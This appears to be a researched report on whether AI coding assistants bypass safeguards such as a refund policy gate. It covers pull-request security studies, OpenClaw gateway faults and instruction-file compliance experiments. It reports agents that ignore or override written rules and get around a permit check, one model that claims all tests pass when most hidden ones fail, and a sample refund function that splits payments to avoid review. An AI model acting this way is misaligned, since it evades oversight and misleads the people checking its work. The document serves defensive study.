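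In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords to find AI-generated pull requests that dealt with security, then checked the matches with a language model, which left 675. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after the change and kept only the new warnings. Of the 675 pull requests, 104 (15%) introduced at least one possible weakness. More than a third of the 853 new warnings concerned inefficient regular expressions, which an attacker can exploit with input that takes the program a very long time to process. The next most common were command injection, where user input ends up in a command to the operating system (13%), and path traversal, where user input gives access to files outside the intended folder (10%).

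The paper breaks the warnings down by assistant and outcome. Adding up the assistants gives these totals:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Reviewers merged about half of the pull requests with Semgrep warnings and about half of those without, so they were not selecting for the absence of warnings. Some reviewers may have looked at the flagged code and correctly decided it was harmless, since a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability.

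Maintainers gave no explanation for 39% of the rejected pull requests, and another 12% had been inactive for too long. Bugs and broken interfaces account for 10.5% of rejections, and poor test results and formatting together for almost 8%. None of the 14 categories is specifically for security flaws, which would presumably count as bugs.

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the same 33,596 pull requests with different keywords, checked the matches by hand and counted 1,293 about security. Of the pull requests that had closed, reviewers merged 61.5% of the security ones and 77.3% of the others. The median time to close was almost four hours for security pull requests and under seven minutes for the rest.

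Reviewers evidently take more care when a pull request is described as security work. The title "Add bulk refunds" contains none of the security keywords that either team used, so both would have put it among the roughly 32,000 ordinary pull requests, half of which closed within seven minutes. Even changes to login and permission code can be hard to recognise from their descriptions. Siddiq and colleagues found that assistants often made these changes as part of a larger feature, without presenting them as security work.

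Seven minutes doesn't necessarily mean carelessness, because many developers may have read the code before the pull request existed. Almost two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, which developers start from their own tools. But at the pace of the Microsoft team that built Copilot Cowork, an engineer who read every pull request would have only about three and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Those engineers read only the riskier ones, so they would have reviewed a new refund tool only if it looked risky.

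### After the merge

Only one of the pull-request studies both follows code after it is merged and compares it with human work. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) added 4,027 human pull requests to the AIDev set and tracked merged changes for 90 days. The human pull requests came from the same months and from projects that also used assistants.

Teams reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for the other three assistants did not differ significantly from the human rate. Kraishan also searched the added code in three common languages for suspicious patterns and found them in 2.9% of the assistants' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 to 96 for the other assistants and the humans.

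By these measures, assistants as a group did no worse than the people working alongside them, though they may have had easier tasks, since nobody assigned the work at random. More importantly for this question, neither measure would detect a bypass. The search covered eight kinds of mistake that are visible in the added lines, such as a hardcoded password, and `bulk_refund` contains none of them. Teams revert a change when they notice something wrong, but the bulk refund works as requested and leaves no trace in the log.

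Even a visible mistake can stay in a project for some time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-written commits in public repositories, describes a database query that would have let an attacker inject their own commands. The query stayed in the repository for several weeks, until the maintainer rewrote that part of the code.

### The engineer who asks for the code

In many teams the first reviewer is the engineer who wrote the prompt. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks didn't mention security, but each involved a security problem.

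The paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, though a later passage gives the number who left it out as 12. Only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

One task was to write an endpoint for updating user profiles. In one session, Gemini's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The engineer immediately saw that a check was missing. After fixing a bug, the other successful participant asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini's response included a denial-of-service risk that he hadn't considered.

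These engineers had just spent part of an hour talking about security, which should have made them more alert than usual. Neither their years of experience nor whether they had learned software engineering before AI tools predicted who would notice a problem. Still, the group was small, no one had more than five years' experience, and nothing depended on the code. One participant was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it at work.

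Bappy and colleagues conclude that with AI assistants, engineers think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. An engineer who writes a refund tool by hand has to choose which function sends the money, and may wonder why the existing tool goes through `gate`. When an assistant writes the tool, it chooses the function, and the engineer has to notice during review that a choice was made.

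### Why a missing call is hard to see

Reviewers usually work from a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. Here are two diffs that would let the shop's agent pay refunds without approval:

```diff
# tools/refund.py (an edit to the old tool)
 def refund(order_id, amount):
-    return gate.pay_refund(order_id, amount)
+    return client.refund(order_id, amount)

# tools/bulk_refund.py (a new file)
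+from payments import client
+
+def bulk_refund(refunds):
+    return [client.refund(order_id, amount) for order_id, amount in refunds]
```

The first diff shows the call to the gate as a deleted line, so even a reviewer who has never heard of the gate would probably ask why it is being removed. The second diff contains no reference to the gate, so to object, a reviewer has to already know the shop's rule or open `refund.py` and wonder why the two tools differ. The tests pass, and nothing in the new file prompts the reviewer to make that comparison.

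A reviewer can recognise a password in the source code as a mistake without knowing the project, but has to know this shop's rules to recognise that a call to `client.refund` is one. In *Design Flaws in AI Generated Code* (Stiefel, 2026), an interview published by Endor Labs, security engineer Srajan Gupta suggests turning a team's design decisions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether every endpoint that requires a login applies the project's login check. Such questions give the reviewer something to look for that isn't in the diff.

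None of these studies showed reviewers both kinds of mistake to see which they missed more often, so the size of the difference is unknown. The difference may matter more as models improve, because the obvious mistakes seem to be getting rarer. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) searched 16 programs by Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for four classic errors, including passwords in the code and personal data in the logs, and found none. A search for a longer list of errors found a few, including one serious one in a file-upload program by Fable 5, which left open a debugging console that an attacker could have used to run any code. But these searches counted insecure things the programs did, so a program that merely leaves out a call can still get a clean result.

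AI reviewers can help, particularly if someone gives them the project's rules. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes how the design software company Figma has AI agents review every pull request using a written threat model with 68 precedents. Only 15% of their warnings were correct at first, but the security team raised that to 80% by labelling eight weeks of false alarms by hand. Figma runs Claude Code and Codex side by side because they catch different bugs. In a test on 66 real vulnerabilities from Figma's own incidents, audits and outside reports, the two together found 75.8% and missed 16.

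### The missing denominator

Mothukuri and Parizi found no missing guards in 336 attempts, while DryRun found one in each of its three games. The results are compatible because Mothukuri and Parizi's detector compares neighbouring routes, so it wouldn't flag a login check that covers all the ordinary routes but none of the WebSocket connections.

A meaningful rate would be the share of edits that went around the guard, out of all edits that gave a program a new way to reach a guarded operation. None of these studies counted those edits. The pull-request studies combine skipped safeguards with slow regular expressions and every other weakness their tools can detect, and skipped safeguards are among the weaknesses those tools detect worst.

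None of these studies looks specifically at the code of deployed agents either, and the rate there could be higher or lower than in web applications. Tools in a harness tend to look alike, so an assistant that copies an existing tool will often copy its call to the gate too. But teams add tools to their agents all the time, and where each tool has to call the gate itself, every new one could omit the call. The studies also don't show whether assistants are worse at this than people. Only Kraishan's study compares the two on merged code, and its measures would have missed the bulk refund whether a person or an assistant wrote it.

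## What has gone wrong in the code of agents already in use?

The public history of security fixes in OpenClaw, a widely used agent, shows how gaps open up around a central check. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant created by the programmer Peter Steinberger. People connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps, and many let it run commands on their computers. A company that finds a bypass in its own refund agent doesn't have to publish anything, but when OpenClaw's developers fix a security flaw, they publish an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Anyone can also see what changed in the code.

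Stanislav Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* counted 73 of these advisories in mid-February 2026. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counted more than 280 by March 18, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers 470. The numbers partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. Fort's company, AISLE, found 15 of the first 73 with an automated system, and by then OpenClaw had 200,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

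Three of the repaired faults are especially close to the bulk refund, and all of them involve a component called the gateway.

### The gateway

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single long-running process that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. Everything else connects to it, including the desktop app, the command line and the devices that the agent can use. A connected program calls the gateway's methods, such as the one that deletes a session. Each program has a set of permissions, called scopes. For example, `operator.pairing` lets a program manage device connections, and `operator.admin` lets it do anything. The gateway rejects a call if the program lacks the scope that the method requires.

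The gateway is OpenClaw's closest equivalent to the shop's policy gate, though it mostly checks who is making a request, while the shop's gate checks what the agent is about to do. Corgea's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* notes that OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat the language model as trusted. Elsewhere, Corgea explains that logged-in operators and installed plugins are trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval rule or a sandbox.

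### Approving a device without checking the approver

Before a new phone or laptop can use the gateway, someone already connected has to approve it. The device requests scopes, and approvers should not be able to grant scopes they lack. Otherwise, anyone with permission to manage devices could gain full access by approving a device that requests every scope.

Before version 2026.3.22 (OpenClaw numbers its versions by date), the gateway didn't enforce this rule. OSV's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* (2026) describes the fix. The central approval function was changed to reject any request for more scopes than the approver had, and the gateway method that called it was changed to pass in the approver's scopes.

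But the gateway method was not the only caller. A plugin offered the same approval as a typed command, `/pair approve`, and the developers hadn't updated it. Here is a simplified version in Python:

```python
# the central approval function
def approve_device(request, caller_scopes=None):
    if caller_scopes is not None:
        if not request.scopes <= caller_scopes:
            return refuse(request)
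    return grant(request)

# the gateway method, repaired in 2026.3.22
approve_device(request, caller_scopes=caller.scopes)

# the /pair approve command, not yet repaired
approve_device(request)
```

The last call runs the central function but skips the comparison inside it because `caller_scopes` is missing. The command had its own check, but as Wu Long explains in *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard*, it confirmed only that the caller had some permission to pair devices, not that this permission covered what the device requested. The function's author could assume that a caller who passed no scopes was trusted, and the plugin's author could assume that the command's check was enough. Wu Long argues that neither assumption was wrong on its own.

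Version 2026.3.28 fixed the fault with eight lines and a test, and the command now passes the caller's scopes along. GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) rates the fault critical. Steinberger, commenting in the Hacker News thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, called the earlier fix incomplete and wrote that the core logic "failed open" when the parameter was missing. He considered the practical risk very low, particularly for people who run OpenClaw only for themselves, because an attacker would already need access to the gateway. Several commenters disagreed, citing a claim that 63% of the gateways exposed to the internet required no login, but others in the thread couldn't find a source for it.

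The edit that left this gap was a security fix. Whoever made it knew the rule and was working on the function that enforces it, but missed one of the callers. A separate approval process for "nodes", the devices that the agent can use, also lacked the comparison until version 2026.3.28, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026).

Corgea describes another fault, fixed in version 2026.4.25, that let a device skip the guard by asking to pair again with an empty set of scopes. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reported that the plugin behind `/pair` had allowed people without pairing permission to issue codes for pairing new devices, as long as they could message the agent.

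### A list that the settings outgrew

OpenClaw's agent can change some of its own settings through a tool that calls the gateway. If it could change all of them, a malicious message or web page could cause the model to switch off a protection. The developers therefore added a guard to the tool that checked each change against a list of protected settings, which they maintained by hand, and allowed changes to any setting not on the list.

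OpenClaw kept gaining settings, but the list wasn't kept up to date. Suppose a programmer adds a setting that routes the agent's network traffic through a proxy. The programmer edits the schema, which defines what settings exist, and writes the code that uses the new one. The feature works, the tests pass, and, as with the shop's refund rule, nothing in the new code looks wrong. But unless the programmer also adds the setting to the list, the model can change the proxy as soon as the setting exists.

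The developers repaired this guard twice within a few days. Before version 2026.4.20, it failed to protect settings including the sandbox policy, the gateway's login and encryption, and the choice of which plugins to run, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026). The first repair left other sensitive settings open, including some that affected how the agent ran commands and where it forwarded credentials. A change to any of these would have survived a restart.

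In version 2026.4.23, the developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones. The model may now change a few prompt and model settings, and some that control how the agent responds to mentions. The guard rejects any other change before the request reaches the gateway. Corgea calls the new guard a "fail-closed allowlist".

If a programmer forgets to add a harmless setting to the new list, the model just can't access it until someone needs it and adds it.

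### An internal client with administrator rights

Plugins can add web addresses, called routes, to the gateway so that outside services can notify the agent of events. Some routes deliberately skip the gateway's login because the plugin verifies incoming messages itself.

Version 2026.3.7 introduced a way for plugins to run subagents, which are agents that do part of a job. A plugin has to call gateway methods to manage its subagents, and the gateway requires every call to come from a client with scopes. The new code met this requirement by creating an artificial client for each call and giving it broad administrator rights.

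A request from outside, with no gateway login, could therefore arrive through a plugin's route and trigger calls that only an administrator should make. GCVE's *GHSA-XW77-45GV-P728* (2026) lists deleting sessions, reading their contents and starting the agent as examples. The gateway still checked permissions, but it checked those of the artificial client, which had administrator rights, and it had no information about who had really sent the request.

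The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.11, four days later judging by the version numbers. OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime* passes on the real client when there is one. For routes that skip the gateway's login, it supplies a client without administrator rights. A new test checks that an attempt to delete a session through such a route is refused.

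The fix had two gaps. If no client was available, the code fell back on the old artificial one, which had administrator rights. OSV's *CVE-2026-35645* (2026) describes the separate vulnerability this fallback created. Mondoo's *Gateway Plugin HTTP auth* explains that routes requiring a gateway login also kept administrator rights, whatever scopes the caller had. The developers fixed both in version 2026.3.25.

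OpenClaw had another fault of this kind in its `/approve` command, which is used to allow or deny a command the agent is waiting to run. A direct call to the gateway required the scope `operator.approvals`, but a typed `/approve` went through an internal client with more privileges, so someone without that scope could still approve commands. GitLab lists an advisory for the fault.

### A check can run and still miss

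In each case OpenClaw had a central check, but a second route led to the same operation without the protection the check was meant to give. The bulk refund had the same problem, but the causes differ in ways that matter for prevention. `bulk_refund` never called the gate. The `/pair approve` command called the central function but did not pass it the information it needed. The settings guard examined every change but used an outdated list. In the plugin fault, the gateway checked the wrong client's permissions.

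A tool that only checked that every route calls the central component would therefore have found nothing wrong with any of the three. James Anderson's 1972 requirement that a system always invoke its monitor is necessary, but the monitor also needs information about who is making each request and what they are requesting.

Failing closed would have made two of the three faults harmless:

| Fault | What the code did | What failing closed would have done |
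|---|---|---|
| Device approval | Granted the request when the approver's scopes were missing | Refused, so `/pair approve` would have stopped working until someone passed the scopes |
| Settings guard | Allowed changes to settings it didn't list | Refused, as it has since 2026.4.23 |
| Plugin routes | Supplied administrator rights on every call | No difference, because the check found every permission it asked for |

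Failing closed would have helped with the fallback left by the first repair, because a call without a client would have failed instead of getting administrator rights. It would not have helped with the original plugin fault, where nothing was missing.

Code elsewhere in OpenClaw makes the same mistake of treating a missing value as permission. GitLab lists a Twitch plugin that let any user who could mention the bot reach the agent if the list of allowed roles was empty. A plugin for phone calls could accept unsigned messages if nobody had configured the key for verifying signatures.

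Many of OpenClaw's other faults arose because it never had a central check. CertiK found more than 60 ways around the lists of permitted senders, spread across more than 20 messaging platforms. It also found similar gaps in the file protections of several modules, because each had its own validation code. Fort noticed the same pattern in AISLE's findings, most of which involved separate pieces of code checking whether a caller was authorised. Moving such checks into one shared component would remove many of these faults. But device approval already had a shared function, and one of its callers still used it wrongly.

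### Did a coding assistant write these faults?

AI wrote a large part of OpenClaw, but nobody has publicly traced these three faults to it.

In late 2025, while building an early version of the agent, Steinberger wrote in the blog post *What Changed Since May* that he no longer read most of his code. He knew how the components fitted together and thought that was usually enough. He also committed changes straight to the main branch without a pull request, though he noted that this wouldn't suit a larger team. In *just talk to it*, he wrote that he built nearly everything with an OpenAI coding model and that his agents made the commits themselves.

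These posts describe one person's habits before the project became popular. By mid-February it had 3,400 open pull requests, which means many other people were proposing changes by the time the three faults became known. Any of them might have written the faulty code, with or without an assistant.

The most systematic attempt to trace such faults is the Vibe Security Radar, run by Georgia Tech's SSLab. According to the lab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the researchers start from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and use the project's history to find the commit that introduced it. They then check that commit for a coding assistant's signature, such as a line naming it as co-author. If they find one, they use a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

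Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, out of 46,831 advisories scanned. Only 24% of those advisories had a fix the researchers could work from. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Some of that increase may reflect more people using assistants that label their work as AI-generated.

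This method can miss many cases. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, told the magazine that OpenClaw had over 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code, but that his team could confirm only about 20 cases because its authors had removed most traces of AI tools. Extrapolating from projects like OpenClaw, he estimated that the true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities across open-source software is five to ten times what the Radar detects. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao also cautioned that finding no sign of AI doesn't mean a human wrote the code.

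The Radar's published figures can't include two of the three faults, because their advisories came out after its coverage ends on March 24. The plugin advisory appeared within the period, on March 13, but it isn't among the ten recent cases shown on the dashboard. The commit message for its fix doesn't mention an assistant, and a fix wouldn't reveal who wrote the original code anyway. OpenClaw therefore shows what this type of fault looks like in a deployed agent, but it doesn't show that coding assistants caused it.

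Five of the ten cases on the dashboard come from OpenClaw, and the Radar links all five to Claude Code. The most relevant is in a plugin for Synology Chat, a messaging service. An owner could restrict the agent to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, the plugin let in anyone who could send it a message. Another plugin, for the messaging app Feishu, checked its list of approved users against display names, which people can change, instead of fixed user IDs. These are the best-documented examples here of AI-written code weakening access control in a deployed agent. However, the checks themselves were flawed, so these are not cases of new code bypassing a working check, and the attribution depends on a signature and a language model's judgement.

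The outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, was a different kind of failure because Kiro misused access it already had to a running system and didn't edit the architecture of a deployed agent.

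## Can written instructions keep an assistant within the architecture?

The shop's refund rule wasn't written down anywhere, so the easiest remedy is to write it down. Before starting work, most coding assistants read an instruction file, a text file in the repository that sets out the project's rules. It is usually named AGENTS.md, which many assistants read, or CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, projects write these files because an assistant often starts a task without the history of code review that teaches human contributors the local norms.

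### From the file to the model

A coding assistant also has a harness, which reads the instruction file at the start of a session and adds its text to the model's input. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude Code adds the text as a user message just after the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any request). The harness doesn't shorten the file or reread it at every turn.

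By the end of a long task, the model may have received the rule along with the engineer's request, dozens of source files and the output of its own tests, all of which affect the next line it writes. Claude Code doesn't check the finished code against CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's documentation describes as "context, not enforced configuration". The documentation recommends using a hook, a script that the harness runs before an action, to block that action regardless of what the model decides.

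People who write instruction files aren't shown which of their rules are enforced. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a language model to identify 870 security rules and compare each with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, Claude Code can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" by refusing the command, but it has no control for "Never put customer secrets in logs" because someone has to judge what counts as a secret. Rules without a control depend on the model following them, unless the team writes its own check.

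### A rule for the shop

The shop could add this to its instruction file:

```markdown
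## Refunds
Pay every refund by calling `gate.pay_refund` in `policy/gate.py`.
No other file may import `payments.client`, not even a script or a nightly job.
Why: the gate logs each refund and holds any above $200 for a person to review.
If a task seems to need another route, stop and ask.
```

With these lines in its context, an assistant working on "add bulk refunds" would probably call the gate for each order. Later requests could still lead it to break the rule or defeat its purpose:

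```python
# Request: "process 500 refunds in under a second"
from payments import client

def fast_refund(refunds):
    return client.refund_batch(refunds)

# Request: "large refunds keep getting stuck, please fix"
from policy import gate

def refund_in_full(order_id, amount):
    while amount > 0:
        part = min(amount, 200)
        gate.pay_refund(order_id, part)
        amount -= part
```

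In `fast_refund`, the assistant has either lost track of the rule or given more weight to the engineer's demand for speed. In `refund_in_full`, it has followed the instruction to call the gate and imported nothing it shouldn't. But the function splits a $900 refund into four payments of $200 and one of $100, and nobody reviews them because none is above the limit.

### How often assistants follow the file

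Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often coding assistants follow written instructions in real projects. They took 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories, had a language model turn the instructions into small checking scripts, and ran the scripts on commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made while those instructions were in force. The method worked for 2,053 instructions. On average, the assistants followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

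Instructions about architecture did worse, at 38.2%, but there were only 40 of them, and the difference from other categories wasn't statistically significant. All of these rates are rough, because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer and some of the scripts were faulty. The researchers checked 94 scripts by hand and found that 29% didn't test the instruction correctly, so assistants may have followed some of the instructions recorded as never followed.

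Two experiments avoid this problem by telling the assistant to put the comment `@tracked` at the top of every function it writes or changes, which is trivial to check. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Making the configuration file 20 times longer made no detectable difference, nor did moving the rule, splitting the file or adding a second file that contradicted the rule. The amount of code did seem to matter, since the odds that the assistant added the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function in a session. The first omission typically came at the fourth function. The decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. If the pattern holds more generally, the assistant is more likely to follow the rule when an engineer asks for one new tool at a time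 than when they ask for fifteen at once.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of the rule on 86 programming tasks. They counted a session as following the rule only if every new or changed function had the comment.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order ("Add the comment ...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
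| Direct order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition ("If you add ...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add ... without ...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. Wording affected Opus 5 much less than Sonnet 5, so it may matter less as models improve. But even with the best wording, Opus 5 broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions. A marker comment doesn't affect whether the code works, so models might follow a rule that protects money more reliably, but nobody has tested that.

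### Better results without obedience

A larger study is more favourable to instruction files, but it measured how often the assistant fixed bugs rather than whether it stayed within an architecture. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The main comparisons used 58 bugs that the assistant had fixed in one or two of three attempts, since rules were unlikely to change the result for bugs it always or never fixed. The assistant fixed 50.0% of these bugs without rules, and 63.8% with either expert-written rules or rule files picked at random.

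Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any set of rules makes the model work more carefully. The gain is uncertain, though, because no single set of rules differed significantly from having none. In their next experiment, the assistant fixed an average of 60.3% of the same bugs over three runs with no rules.

They also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and retested the assistant on 35 bugs. Removing any one of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered success by more than five points. Removing any one of four positive directives, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than five points. Removing any of the other 11 rules made little difference. Only one of the 18 results was statistically significant, and it wouldn't have survived a correction for testing so many rules.

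These results don't show whether the assistant followed the rules. A run counted as a success if the fix passed the project's tests, and the shop's bulk refund also passed its tests. The experiments also left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of the collection and are the kind the shop needs.

The difference in what was measured may explain why prohibitions did well here and poorly in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues. An assistant obeys "do not refactor unrelated code" by doing less, but it has to do something extra to obey "never add a function without the comment". The shop's rule also requires something extra, a call to the gate, so beginning it with a direct order is probably sensible.

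### When a rule competes with something else

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants keep following a rule when the surrounding code contains arguments against it. They used OpenCode, an open-source assistant that puts the text of AGENTS.md into the system prompt, with three fairly small models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each run had 12 programming tasks and one rule, and the researchers did ten runs for each combination of model, rule and pressure.

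One rule required every sensitive payment function to check the user's login token again instead of relying on an earlier check. The code contained comments against this rule, on the grounds that the extra check added about 150 milliseconds and the gateway had already checked the token. The researchers also reversed each rule, so that the file required the less secure option and the comments gave reasons for the more secure one.

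| What the file required | What happened when comments argued against it |
|---|---|
| Repeat the authentication check | Mostly held |
| Skip the repeated check to save time | GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth task; the others rarely did |
| Keep passwords out of the source code | Mostly held |
| Put test passwords in the source code | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it more and more often |
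| Anonymise customer data | Held with GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, but Grok Code Fast 1 broke it |
| Send customer data without anonymising it | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke it |

Models followed rules in favour of security and privacy more reliably than rules against them. That is encouraging for the shop, provided the model treats the refund rule as a security rule. But in one of the privacy runs, Grok acknowledged the anonymisation policy in its own comments and then overrode it, citing arguments it had found in the code.

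The authentication test was also lenient. The instruction file had about 300 lines and spelled out the required check for 12 modules, including the one for refunds. The researchers measured compliance by searching the code for the call, so a check that ran only after the payment would have counted as compliant. Some of the failed OpenEMR attempts ran the check too late in this way.

Rules can also clash with the task or with each other. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four assistants a 278-word file of instructions. One rule was to do exactly what the task required, and another was to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The tasks didn't require these keys. Three of the assistants followed the task, and their scores hardly changed. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.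 In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Idempotency keys are a sensible precaution in payment software, so even a good rule can break work that used to succeed.

### Asking for secure code

Instructions can also ask for security in general rather than a particular safeguard. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five combinations of assistant and model build the same small website with a login. The basic prompt didn't mention security, and the "secure" prompt added only that word. The standards-based prompt also included guidelines from NIST SP 800-63B, a US government standard for logins. Finally, the researchers asked each assistant to check its code against the guidelines and fix what was missing.

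With the basic prompt, none of the five websites locked an account after repeated wrong passwords or logged out idle users. When the prompt included the word "secure", only the one built by Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 did these things. General security advice also did little in *A.S.E 2.0*. With the guidelines, four of the five locked accounts and four logged out idle users, and after the review all five did both. Two still had no defence against cross-site request forgery, where another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. The guidelines didn't mention it. The paper reports one website per combination and prompt, so chance may account for some of the differences.

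A team could automate the standards-based prompt. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment with a server that compares each task with a manual of security requirements and gives the model those that seem to apply. Farinha created both the manual and the server. On 59 short Python tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed every security test 44.1% of the time without the requirements and 78.0% with them. When Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web services from BaxBench, the share of working programs that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86% with the requirements.

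However, more of the programs failed their functional tests. On BaxBench, 26 of the 28 programs worked without the requirements and 21 worked with them, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. On the Python tasks, the share that were both working and secure rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but with so few tasks this could be chance. Some of the failures were arguably the benchmark's fault. For example, one program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test user's password was `pass1`.

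Both experiments suggest that models can often build a protection but don't do so unless asked. The request has to cover the specific protection needed, and a general manual wouldn't mention the shop's gate. In one BaxBench scenario, none of the 41 requirements the server supplied concerned slow regular expressions, and the program still failed the test for them.

### Writing the rules before the code

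In spec-driven development, an engineer writes a description of what the program should do, and the assistant turns that description into a plan, a list of tasks and finally the code. *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (Marri, 2026) adds a "constitution", a document of security rules that every later step must follow. The paper's example constitution is for a bank and has 15 rules, each with a reason and a recommended way to satisfy it. One rule requires a permission check on every access to a resource. A table links the rules to the files and lines that implement them.

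To test the method, one developer spent two weeks building a banking application with Claude. Marri reports 73% fewer security defects than in unconstrained AI-written code. One application isn't enough to determine how much of that reduction came from the constitution. The constitution also guided the choice of libraries, and some of these protect the program by themselves. For example, normal use of the database library prevents SQL injection. Some of the code is also hard to misuse. The function that looks up an account requires the customer's ID, so a call without it causes an error, whereas OpenClaw approved the request when `caller_scopes` was left out.

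Writing the rules first forces someone to decide, before any refund code exists, that refunds go through the gate, and an auditor can use the table to find the gate. But the table wouldn't reveal a bypass, because it lists only the places that follow each rule, and `bulk_refund.py` would be missing from it.

### What text does well

The shop's few lines of instructions take minutes to write and work with any assistant that reads the file. In *A.S.E 2.0*, the most common problem was that the model had never seen a sufficient safeguard. An instruction file gives the model the safeguard directly, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

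The file can also explain the reason for a rule. An import checker would accept `refund_in_full`, which imports only the gate. But an assistant that knows a person is supposed to review large refunds might realise that splitting one into five payments avoids that review. No simple check can decide whether a log entry contains a customer's secret, so a written rule may be the best protection available.

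It is less clear that giving reasons makes assistants more likely to follow rules. In the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, adding a reason made no real difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance with Sonnet 5 and raised it with gpt-oss-120b. But the experiment used a rule about a marker comment, which takes no judgment to follow, so it couldn't show whether a reason helps in a case the rule's author didn't foresee.

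### The permit that agents kept skipping

Christopher Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes three weeks of trying to make Claude follow one rule. To slow down the AI agents he was using to build Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during concerts, he required every pull request to include a permit. This file recorded what the change covered, how risky it was and where to find evidence that it worked. An automated check on the shared repository failed any pull request without a permit, and AGENTS.md included a warning to agents not to treat it as optional.

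One agent read and acknowledged the rule, then submitted a pull request without a permit. Meiklejohn responded by adding more text to AGENTS.md. He then added a script to stop such submissions before they left the developer's machine. Someone had to install the script in each copy of the repository, so he added tooling to install it. Three more pull requests arrived with missing or broken permits. At one point the script checked the files in the working folder instead of the ones the agent was submitting. A later version rewrote the evidence file before each submission, then blocked every submission because the file had changed.

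Meiklejohn counted nine times that agents skipped, broke or got around the permit. Claude wrote most of the repairs, and Meiklejohn admits he approved them because they felt like progress. He argues that an agent won't stop to install a tool that doesn't help with its task. He compares the permit to a height-limit sign outside a parking garage, which a driver can ignore, whereas a steel bar at the same height would stop the vehicle.

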